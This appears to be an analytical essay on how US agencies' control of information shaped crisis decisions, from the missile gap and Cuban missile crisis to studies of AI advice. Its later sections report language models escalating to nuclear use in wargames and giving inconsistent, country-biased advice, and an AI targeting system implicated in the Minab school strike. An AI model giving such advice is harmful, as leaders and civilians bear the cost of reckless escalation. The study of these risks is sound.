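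The CIA accepted the figure at first. Howard Stoertz, who worked on the estimates, recalled in American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Howard Stoertz, 1986* that the large disagreements between agencies came later. By the summer of 1958, CIA scientists had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. The company that made the American Atlas missile thought a new design needed at least 20 tests to become reliable. As the expected tests failed to appear, the CIA lowered its forecasts and the agencies began to disagree.

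The table compares their estimates of Soviet ICBMs on launchers with the number of launchers that analysts later established.

| Date of estimate | Forecast for | CIA (main estimate) | Air Force | Army and Navy | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 | 50 | 4 |
| August 1960 | Mid-1963 | 400 | 700 | 200 | 91 |
| June 1961 | Mid-1961 | 50 to 100 | At least 120 | "A few" | 4 |
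| June 1961 | Mid-1963 | 150 to 300 | 550 | 100 to 200 | 91 |

Each service's estimate of Soviet forces suited its budget. A large Soviet force justified more American bombers and missiles, which the Air Force would operate. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and the Navy was building submarines to carry its own missiles. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took the low estimates seriously, partly because the Army and Navy had so much to gain from them.

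But the Army and Navy came closest, even though their 1960 forecast for the following year was more than 12 times too high. An agency's interest in a number is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it wrong. The Navy may also have been lucky, since Keith Brewer, whom Kaplan describes as the head of naval intelligence, had refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had an atomic bomb.

Budget interests explain only part of the error. British analysts made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs from much the same raw intelligence, probably because they started from different assumptions. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) concludes that the American estimates contributed to the scare but did not cause it. It puts more weight on the shock of Soviet success in space. The agency was defending its own record, but senators and newspapers were indeed easily alarmed after Sputnik.

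### Who could check the figures

The Air Force had the most influence over people with no other source of information. The RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the Air Force, stopped receiving the national estimates after 1958 and saw only Air Force figures. When its analysts calculated whether American bombers would survive a surprise attack, they assumed 150 or 250 Soviet missiles instead of 500 and thought they were being cautious. They didn't know that some intelligence agencies expected only 50.

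Senator Stuart Symington, a former Air Force secretary, also relied on the Air Force's figures. A friend who worked for the maker of the Atlas missile told him that the CIA was hiding Soviet tests. Symington took the charge to Dulles and then to Eisenhower. Kennedy used the missile gap against the Republicans in the 1960 election.

Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap. In 1958 he asked his staff secretary, Andrew Goodpaster, to find out why the Soviet bombers predicted by earlier estimates had never appeared. Goodpaster reported that those estimates had relied on false assumptions about a second Bison bomber factory and production rates. Eisenhower therefore distrusted the new missile estimates, but he couldn't give all his reasons in public without revealing secret spy flights. Despite his doubts, alarm about Soviet missiles shaped American budgets, and the government started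 or sped up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes after Sputnik.

The Air Force also withheld some of its evidence from the other agencies, briefing them early in 1960 on suspected launch sites without sharing the underlying data. Earl McFarland, an Air Force colonel who chaired the joint committee on missile intelligence, had to demand a written version of the briefing from his own service. Analysts from several agencies then examined about 95 locations, confirmed only the known test range at Tyuratam, and judged four others possible. A failure to find missiles could not disprove the theory, held by some officers at Strategic Air Command, which operated the bombers, that the Soviet Union was hiding them in barns and monasteries.

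To settle the matter, the government needed pictures of most of the Soviet Union. Eisenhower had approved a high-flying spy plane, the U-2, in late 1954 and put the CIA in charge of it. The agency bought the aircraft with about $22 million from a secret reserve, so it didn't have to wait for a new appropriation, and the Air Force supplied the engines. U-2s flew over the Soviet Union 24 times, but they couldn't cover enough of it. The flights ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

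In August 1960, a satellite called Corona returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. Eisenhower had approved Corona as a CIA programme, with the Air Force as a partner. Over the next year, better pictures showed that many suspected launch sites were something else or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel who spied for the United States and Britain, reported that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was bluffing.

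In May 1961, CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* estimated that the Soviet Union would probably have 50 to 100 missiles that summer, but noted that a strict reading of the evidence could justify fewer than 50. In September the national estimate fell to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still disagreed and predicted a much faster Soviet buildup than the other agencies expected. The United States had in fact been ahead since 1961 at the latest, and probably since 1959. The first Soviet ICBM was so large and awkward to fuel that Moscow had deployed very few while it developed better ones.

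The correction came while Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to leave Berlin. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, publicly described American nuclear superiority in some detail. Khrushchev could no longer rely on the bluff, and some historians think this encouraged him to look for another way to threaten the United States.

### Cuba and Allison's three models

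In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba. A U-2 photographed them on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. He gathered a group of advisers, known as the ExComm, who discussed an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade. Kennedy announced the blockade on 22 October. Six days later Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a promise not to invade Cuba and a secret assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

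Graham Allison used the Cuban missile crisis to compare three ways of explaining what governments do, first in a 1969 article and then in *Essence of Decision* (1971). Model I treats a government as one person choosing the best means to an end. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from home, so under this model it moved shorter-range ones to Cuba as a quick and fairly cheap remedy. Kennedy likewise chose a blockade because it pressured Khrushchev but gave him time to retreat.

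Model II explains government actions as the output of large organisations following their routines. Soviet crews in Cuba laid out their anti-aircraft sites in the same pattern they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them. The crews also did little at first to camouflage the missiles. A single planner who cared about secrecy would have insisted on better concealment, but units that had never needed to hide such sites at home might build them the usual way.

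Model III, which Allison developed with Morton Halperin, is bureaucratic politics, or bargaining among departments. One of its predictions, which Allison summed up as "where you stand depends on where you sit," is that officials tend to recommend what suits their departments.

Several of Allison's examples concerned organisations that controlled what Kennedy could see or do. Historians have since gained access to naval records, Soviet documents and Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings, and this evidence supports some of his examples better than others.

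### The flights, the air strike and the blockade

The CIA had been flying U-2s over Cuba, but in October the Pentagon wanted the Air Force to take over, arguing that the government could explain a military pilot more easily than a spy if Cuban defences shot down a plane. Kennedy had approved a flight over western Cuba by 10 October, and on 12 October the Air Force won control of it. Air Force pilots had to borrow the CIA's U-2s, which flew higher than the Air Force's own. Marshall Carter, the CIA's deputy director, criticised the arrangement.

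Allison blamed the dispute between the CIA and the Air Force for much of a ten-day delay in discovering the missiles. Later research, especially by the historian Max Holland, found that a decision in September mattered more. After one U-2 strayed over Soviet territory and China shot down another, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, pressed for flights that mostly avoided the interior of Cuba. For more than five weeks, no U-2 photographed the area where the missiles were arriving. The dispute delayed discovery by a few days at most, and cloud caused some of that delay. The longer gap arose because civilian officials worried about the diplomatic consequences of losing another plane, which was reasonable given what they knew.

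Better photographs might not have changed minds before October. On 19 September, intelligence analysts concluded in a national estimate that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba. John McCone, who had replaced Dulles as head of the CIA, disagreed with his own analysts. He had the same evidence but reasoned that the new anti-aircraft missiles must be protecting something valuable.

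Kennedy at first leaned towards an air strike on the missiles in Cuba. On 21 October General Walter Sweeney of the Air Force told him that an attack would probably not destroy every missile. Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the best they could promise was to destroy 90 percent of the known missiles. According to notes by Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, the known missiles were probably no more than 60 percent of the total, so a successful strike might have destroyed only about 54 percent of all the missiles.

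Allison argued that the Air Force had based its proposals on an existing plan for war with Cuba, which made a small, precise strike look impossible. The recordings show that its planners had a better case than this suggests. The chiefs also wanted to hit airfields and anti-aircraft sites because aircraft based in Cuba could attack American planes or cities, and Taylor had warned on the first day that no strike would be complete. Kennedy depended on the Air Force to predict how well its own operation would work. Its estimate was unwelcome and made attacking less attractive, even though its chief of staff, Curtis LeMay, wanted to attack.

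No department knew the most dangerous facts. American intelligence thought there were roughly 10,000 Soviet troops in Cuba, when there were about 42,000. It also failed to discover that these troops had around 100 short-range nuclear weapons, which they could have used against an invasion. Consulting different advisers would not have given Kennedy this information.

The Navy enforced the blockade. In a famous scene, McNamara asked Admiral George Anderson how he would stop the first ship, and Anderson pointed to the Navy's manual. Allison took this from a journalist's account, and also suggested that the Navy had failed to move the blockade line closer to Cuba as Kennedy wanted. Dan Caldwell checked naval records in 1978 and found no such disobedience. The recordings also show that McNamara told Kennedy the Navy would drop small practice charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface. Neither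 man knew that the submarines carried nuclear torpedoes.

The Navy's control of information also delayed news that Kennedy needed. On the morning of 24 October, his advisers thought Soviet ships were about to reach the blockade. Michael Dobbs later reconstructed the ships' positions in *One Minute to Midnight* (2008) and found that the main missile-carrying ships had turned back more than a day earlier and were hundreds of miles away. The Navy had received radio bearings overnight that pointed to this, but its officers wanted confirmation before telling the White House. Such caution about weak evidence is normally sensible in an intelligence office, but here it meant the president spent several hours preparing for a confrontation at sea that wasn't going to happen.

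Another of Allison's examples was mostly wrong. He wrote that Kennedy had ordered the American missiles out of Turkey before the crisis and that the bureaucracy had ignored him. The documents show that Kennedy had asked officials to study removing the missiles, and historians have found no firm order to remove them.

### Presidents choose whom to hear

Stephen Krasner's objection to Model III, that presidents choose whom to listen to, fits the Cuban crisis well. Kennedy picked the members of the ExComm, including his brother Robert, who was attorney general, and Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who held no office. On 27 October he settled the secret assurance about Turkey with a handful of them and did not tell the rest.

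The advisers' views also did not match their jobs. McNamara, who ran the Pentagon, was an early supporter of the blockade. Acheson, a diplomat, wanted an air strike, as did the Treasury secretary, Douglas Dillon, at first. The Joint Chiefs did favour an attack, as the theory predicts.

Jonathan Bendor and Thomas Hammond went further in *Rethinking Allison's Models* (1992), arguing that the models are too loosely stated to test. Model I doesn't specify whether a rational government has one goal or several, or how certain it is about the results of its actions, and the prediction depends on both. In Model II, Allison inferred that organisations with simple routines must behave simply, but simple rules can combine to produce very complicated behaviour, as in a chess program. Model III contains so many influences that an analyst can fit it to almost any outcome. Bendor and Hammond also pointed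 out that there may be little bargaining to study when a president appoints people who share the same aims.

These objections weaken Model III more than they weaken the idea of an information advantage. A president can dismiss a defence secretary who gives bad advice, but first has to recognise that it is bad. *The Role of Advisors* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) takes the middle position that leaders depend on advisers for information and analysis, but also design the process that limits the advisers' influence.

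### What diplomats and defence officials told presidents

A single crisis can't show whether a department changes what its officials know, what they recommend, or both. The political scientist Robert Schub tested each effect separately in *Informing the Leader* (2022). The study covers 61 occasions when the United States considered using force, from the Eisenhower administration through the Carter administration. It uses 5,404 statements by 176 people, drawn from 382 documents that were either memos to the president or records of meetings he attended.

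Schub first sorted 475 passages by hand into two groups. Military passages dealt with matters such as the size, quality and location of enemy forces. Political ones concerned the enemy's internal unity, its will to fight, and whether a victory on the battlefield would produce the desired result. A computer program then learned which words were typical of each group and classified the remaining text. It used a method called naive Bayes, in which the probability that a text belongs to category *c* is proportional to

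P(*c*) × P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*),

where P(*c*) is how common the category is and each P(*w* | *c*) is how often a word appears in texts of that category. The method is "naive" because it treats each word as independent of the others. It still classified 88 percent of texts correctly in tests. To measure uncertainty, Schub counted words such as "possibility" and "approximately".

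The State Department's advice was about 60 percent more likely than other bodies' to be mainly political. When Schub compared all the bodies within the same crisis, that gap shrank and could have been due to chance. But even within the same crisis, the State Department's advice was more than twice as likely as defence officials' to be mainly political. Defence officials' advice was mainly political in 21 percent of cases.

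Diplomats also sounded less sure. About 5.6 percent of the State Department's words expressed uncertainty, compared with 5.0 percent for the other bodies. The difference was small overall but larger when each side discussed its own subject. Diplomats talking about politics used about 38 percent more uncertain language than defence officials talking about military matters. For example, before American troops intervened in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were confident that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island, while Thomas Mann of the State Department warned that the loyalties of troops outside the capital were still unclear.

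Schub attributes most of this to the subject matter. Analysts can photograph a missile site or count aircraft, but they can't as easily observe whether an enemy's generals will stay loyal or how much suffering its population will accept. State Department officials sounded slightly less certain even on military topics, which gives some support to another explanation, that the department attracts cautious people or trains its staff to be cautious.

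Recommendations didn't divide the same way. Civilian Pentagon officials took the more aggressive position in 30 percent of cases, State Department officials did in 25 percent, and the two groups didn't really differ in nearly half. Some officials changed sides from one crisis to the next. In 1969, Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia, and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved of it. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial areas of Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers accepted it.

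Counting words is a crude way to measure uncertainty because it doesn't show whether an official had good reason for doubt. The 2022 study also measures only what presidents heard, not how it affected their decisions. Schub and three colleagues examined that effect in 2024, using records of 2,685 discussions between presidents and advisers from 1947 to 1988. They found that presidents were more likely to choose aggressive policies when hawkish advisers took up more of the discussion, even after accounting for the president's own views. The effect came from the advisers' personal attitudes, and hawkish advisers could come from any department.

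### Do officers favour force more than civilians?

In *Soldiers, Statesmen, and Cold War Crises* (1977), Betts compared the advice of American officers and civilian officials in 20 decisions about whether to intervene abroad and 10 about whether to escalate, including cases from Korea, Berlin, Cuba and Vietnam. Senior officers were generally no more eager than civilians to start using force. Once the United States was fighting, they tended to want more force than civilians did, and sooner. Their advice had the most influence when they opposed an intervention, because few presidents wanted to start a war their senior officers had warned against.

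A comparison between countries seems to point the other way. Sechser (2004) describes *Are Soldiers Less War-Prone than Statesmen?* as the first quantitative test of whether officers are more cautious than civilian leaders. In the test, states under military rule were significantly more likely to start armed conflicts than states under civilian control. Sechser suggests that officers have strong incentives to promote the use of force, and that they hold back when civilian leaders can punish them for failure.

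The two findings are compatible because Betts studied officers who advised elected presidents, while Sechser studied states where officers often had no civilian superior. Territorial threats may also explain the difference between countries. Military governments are more common in countries whose neighbours threaten their territory, and those countries have more to fight about whoever governs them. Later research that accounted for territorial rivalries found no link between military rule and conflict.

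Betts's evidence and Schub's are more relevant to the United States, and neither gives much reason to expect the Pentagon to push for war in every crisis. The Cuban missile crisis is a partial exception, because the Joint Chiefs kept recommending an attack after Kennedy had chosen the blockade.

### The effects of an information advantage

A defence ministry can distort a decision without wanting a war. Schub's results suggest that a leader who hears mostly from defence officials, because their reports are the fastest and most detailed, would learn a great deal about the enemy's forces but less about its politics, and would hear fewer doubts. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the White House limited the State Department's role in planning. Senior officials expected the country to become stable soon after Saddam Hussein fell and underestimated its political divisions, a mistake that better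 intelligence about Iraqi tanks would not have corrected.

The missile gap shows that a department has the greatest advantage over people who can see its conclusions but not its evidence. RAND employed some of the country's best analysts, but their calculations were misleading because the Air Force supplied the starting figures. Proctor's staff had less experience with aircraft than the Air Force did, but they could see the original photographs. If one department had a much better AI model for sorting intercepted messages or satellite images, the others would face a similar difficulty. Seeing the model's summaries would give them little protection unless they also had the underlying material and people able to examine it.

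A second source requires money as well as access. Studying the tail numbers took only a few analysts and someone else's pictures, whereas the U-2 and Corona were major programmes. The CIA needed them because even skilled analysts couldn't prove from the old evidence that the Soviet missiles weren't there. The programmes took several years to produce results, far longer than the Cuban crisis lasted, so a leader who waits for a crisis before funding a second source will probably have to manage without one.

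How departments share information with each other and with the leader also matters. Jost (2023), in *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China’s International Crises*, distinguishes three arrangements. In integrated institutions, departments can reach the leader and question one another's reports, which improves the information they provide. Fragmented institutions cut departments off from the leader. In siloed institutions, departments report to the leader but share little with each other, so none can easily correct another's mistakes. Jost finds that miscalculation is more likely in fragmented and siloed institutions. The Air Force's private list of launch sites is a good example of a silo, and the joint review in 1960 was an attempt to get departments to share such information.

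Jost (2024), in *Bureaucracies at War*, tests the argument on a new data set covering many countries and on detailed histories of China, India, Pakistan and the United States. One misjudgement in these histories was Mao Zedong's belief in 1969 that ambushing Soviet troops on the border would make Moscow ease tensions. The Cultural Revolution had by then thrown China's foreign ministry into disorder. Miscalculation is hard to code, because the outcome of a gamble doesn't reliably show whether it was sensible. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a leader who has already decided on a risky policy may shut out the departments likely to object.

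In Jost's account, a well-informed and well-connected bureaucracy can punish a leader, for example by leaking damaging information or supporting a rival. Leaders who fear this may deliberately choose a weaker bureaucracy, even though it gives worse advice. A legislature can pay for a foreign ministry's analysts and computers, but a leader who sees the ministry as a threat can still keep its officials out of meetings.

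## AI advice in simulated crises and in the 2026 Iran war

The presidents and advisers whom Schub and Jost studied worked without AI. Most evidence about AI in crises comes from simulations, in which language models choose between peaceful and violent actions, and from the war with Iran, in which American forces used AI to find and attack targets. Neither directly shows how a model's advice would affect a leader deciding whether to go to war.

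### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight invented countries for 14 turns, each representing a day. In each game, the same model controlled all eight countries. On every turn, a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models from three starting points (an invasion, a cyberattack and a world without open conflict) and ran ten games for each combination, or 150 in all.

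The researchers sorted the actions into six levels of severity and gave level *x* a score of 2ˣ − 4. A conciliatory action scored −2, a violent non-nuclear one 28 and a nuclear one 60. In the games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score rose from about 10 to 26. Military strength grew under every model, and scores sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn for no obvious reason.

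GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched a nuclear strike. In the games that began peacefully, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of GPT-3.5's actions and about 7 percent of GPT-4-Base's. GPT-4-Base is a version of GPT-4 without the training to follow instructions and avoid harm. Rivera and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that the models had learned from a scholarly literature that pays more attention to how conflicts escalate than to how they calm down.

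*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a simulated crisis. The experts worked in 48 teams, each advising the president as National Security Council officials after a large group of Chinese militia boats had confronted an American aircraft carrier and its escorts near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o then simulated similar teams. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. That number fell to 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more capable models resembled the experts less.

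The simulated teams were more likely than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, so not all the differences were towards violence. But GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the experts to let a new AI weapon select targets. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese boats more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation.

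The simulated discussions also had too little disagreement, which Lamparth and colleagues describe as "farcical harmony". Making the players pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" had no significant effect on the outcome. A leader who rehearsed a meeting with such a simulation would miss the disagreements that make a meeting useful.

### Nuclear crisis games in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between newer models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power in a crisis with a rival. On each turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next action, and chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war. Occasionally the game replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the model whose action was replaced knew that this was an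 accident.

The table gives the share of each model's 14 appearances in which it reached each level. A game that a model played against itself counts as two appearances.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Use of tactical nuclear weapons | Threat of strategic nuclear attack | Full strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
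| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The accident rule caused both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars, although the model had already chosen an extreme nuclear action each time. Gemini deliberately chose full nuclear war once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

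GPT-5.2 seemed to behave very differently when it faced a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline (17 percent) and in all eight with one. These samples are too small to give precise rates, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. However, the games with deadlines also had different stories, so Payne could not fully separate the two effects.

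### The CSIS benchmarks

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tested models on a much larger scale with Scale AI, a company that also develops AI for the US military. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) wrote 151 scenarios and asked eight American and Chinese models what a named country should do in each. They varied the country and the wording, gave each model every prompt five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers.

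Half the scenarios concerned escalation. In these, the models could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, which used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's games but almost never recommended them in CSIS's benchmark. This is partly because a game gives a model many chances to use a weapon, while each benchmark prompt gives it one. But the models in Payne's games also faced an escalating opponent, and every game had a winner.

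The models often changed their answers when the benchmark repeated a question. All five attempts agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation. Repeating the question helps, but a consistent model isn't necessarily cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

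The models' choices also varied with the country they were advising. They chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea, 20 percent for Pakistan and 10 percent for the United States. Some of this variation may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a small sample of answers advising China, a quarter cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

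An earlier benchmark by much of the same team found almost the opposite pattern for conventional military force. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven older models on 66,473 questions, made by varying the countries in 400 scenarios. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. A later conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), added a model from DeepSeek. CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* reports that all eight models gave more escalatory advice to the United States, Britain and France. The comparison is imperfect because the two benchmarks used different models, but it suggests that testing a model on conventional crises is a poor way to predict its advice in nuclear ones.

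### What simulations cannot show

Small changes to a prompt can alter a model's advice. In the 2026 benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate of nuclear options by about 8 percentage points, although five of the eight models did not change significantly. In other research cited in the benchmark paper, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

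The options listed in a prompt also affect what models recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control. All 14 proposed conditional cooperation, which was not one of the original options of cooperating or refusing.

In the games run by Rivera and Payne, the models acted as leaders, and their choices took effect automatically. A real adviser has to persuade someone who has other information and advisers and can refuse. In the CSIS benchmarks, models make recommendations, which is closer to how they would probably be used, but no person receives them. The results therefore don't show whether a president would follow an aggressive recommendation or dismiss it.

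These simulations also have no real stakes. Human wargames have the same weakness, so comparing models with human players in the same game is more informative than counting a model's nuclear strikes. Of these studies, only the one by Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison. None of the studies tested the strongest models available in December 2026 or a model that an army or foreign ministry had adapted with its own documents and instructions.

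Departments that all buy the same model may not get independent advice. CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address* warns that general-purpose models can confidently give dangerously biased recommendations in a crisis. If the State Department and the Pentagon asked the same model, both could get the same wrong answer, and each might take the other's as confirmation.

### How people treat AI advice

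Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is called algorithm aversion. Both have contributed to deaths. In 2003, errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

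Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both tendencies on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants looked briefly at pictures of aircraft and judged from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. An adviser, described as an AI or a human analyst, then usually gave an answer, which was sometimes wrong. Participants could then change their own answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly averse to it, people who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most.

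In 2025 Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier rounds, where a careful participant could see the right answer. After adjusting for factors such as age and knowledge of AI, they found that when the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent. Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch when the instructions described the adviser as thoroughly tested.

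The same study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. For cadets, it is based on 516 trials, which is roughly the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

In a larger experiment, 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a replica of a real AI targeting system did tend to distrust its advice. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they were especially distrustful when a strike was likely to cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the system's recommendations reduced this distrust and led to more thoughtful judgements.

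These results are only partly reassuring about soldiers' judgement. The cadets are students, and identifying an aircraft in a survey is much easier than working through hundreds of targets during a war. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite also found that people make more automation errors when a system is consistently accurate, so a better model could make its users less careful.

There is less evidence about decisions by senior officials. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about what would make them trust AI in strategic decisions, but their answers may not match how they would behave. None of these experiments studied diplomats or presidential advisers weighing a model's recommendation. These officials would also have a harder task than the cadets, who had a printed guide to wing shapes, because no guide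 can show whether an enemy government is bluffing.

### Maven in the war with Iran

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, began as a Pentagon project for analysing drone footage. It now combines images with other intelligence, identifies possible targets and passes them to commanders. Before the Iran war, about 20 people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the invasion of Iraq. Kahn and colleagues write that in the Iran war, Maven gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days.

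Newsweek (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, but many teams work at the same time, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each target. The figure also doesn't separate targets that Maven found from those planners had listed before the war. It is good evidence that the campaign was fast, but only weak evidence of how much AI sped it up.

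These reports describe how American forces fought after the president decided to attack. They don't show that Maven or any other AI system influenced the decision to start the war. An officer selecting a target needs to know what a building is and who is inside, while a president considering war needs to know how the enemy, its allies and its population will respond.

The two decisions can still affect each other, because a mistake in choosing targets can give the president a second crisis. In 1999, during a war with Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people and causing a serious dispute with China. AI played no part in the mistake. The CIA, a civilian agency, had proposed the target using an outdated map, and the databases meant to catch such errors listed the embassy at its old address.

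### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. At least 123 of the dead were children.

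President Trump at first blamed Iran for the school strike. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike, but had not released its findings by late November. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) reported the same month, in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, that members of Congress were demanding the investigation's findings.

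The most detailed public explanation of the school strike comes from a Bloomberg investigation in September, which relied on officials involved in the unpublished review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, old satellite images, too much reliance on AI, and staff cuts at the office that works to protect civilians. Калинин (2026), in *Провал разведки и технологий*, a Ukrainian news report, gives a similar account, but both articles repeat Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't confirm each other. Erfan's headline is an overstatement, because the Pentagon has not publicly blamed AI and the officials named several causes.

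Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Both could be true. The software could have worked as designed but relied on a database in which someone had listed the building as a military site years earlier.

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. That does not show how much the AI mattered, because an officer could make the final decision after studying recent images for an hour or by approving a recommendation within seconds. Livingstone (2026) reported in March, in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, that a Ukrainian drone developer thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous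 warfare, but the developer had no inside knowledge of the investigation.

It is also unclear which AI was involved. Maven combines image recognition, databases and language models. At the time, it reportedly used Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon replaced after a dispute with the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes and that he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this one. The remedy would depend on whether the error came from a misread photograph, an old record or a faulty summary.

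Investigators would need the system's logs to establish when Maven's data on the school was last updated, what the people approving the strike saw, how long they took, and whether anyone raised a doubt. Outsiders would also need to know whether analysts working without Maven would have caught the error. The reported causes are consistent with each other, since a faster system would send commanders outdated information sooner, and a smaller civilian-protection staff had less chance to stop it. But until the Pentagon publishes its findings, outsiders cannot say how much of the blame belongs to AI.

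### AI tools for diplomats and White House staff

The State Department's AI tools are useful but far more modest than the Pentagon's. Jensen and colleagues note in their 2025 benchmark that the department set up a hub to encourage staff to experiment with AI in diplomatic work. Since 2024 it has also had StateChat, an internal chatbot that can draft, summarise and translate unclassified documents. Another tool, Northstar, collects and summarises foreign news and social media. These tools save time, but they don't combine secret reports from many sources on one screen for diplomats, as Maven does for the Pentagon.

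| Body | General AI tools | Specialised AI for crises | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Department | StateChat | Northstar, for foreign media | About $50 billion for all diplomacy and foreign aid in 2026 |
| National Security Council staff | Little public information | Little public information | Less than $20 million a year in its own budget |
| Pentagon | GenAI.mil | Maven, for intelligence and targeting | $46 billion requested for AI infrastructure alone |

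The figures in the money column are not directly comparable, because Congress has not provided the $46 billion the Pentagon requested, and the other two figures cover far more than AI. Still, the Pentagon asked for nearly as much for AI infrastructure as the country spends in a year on diplomacy and foreign aid combined.

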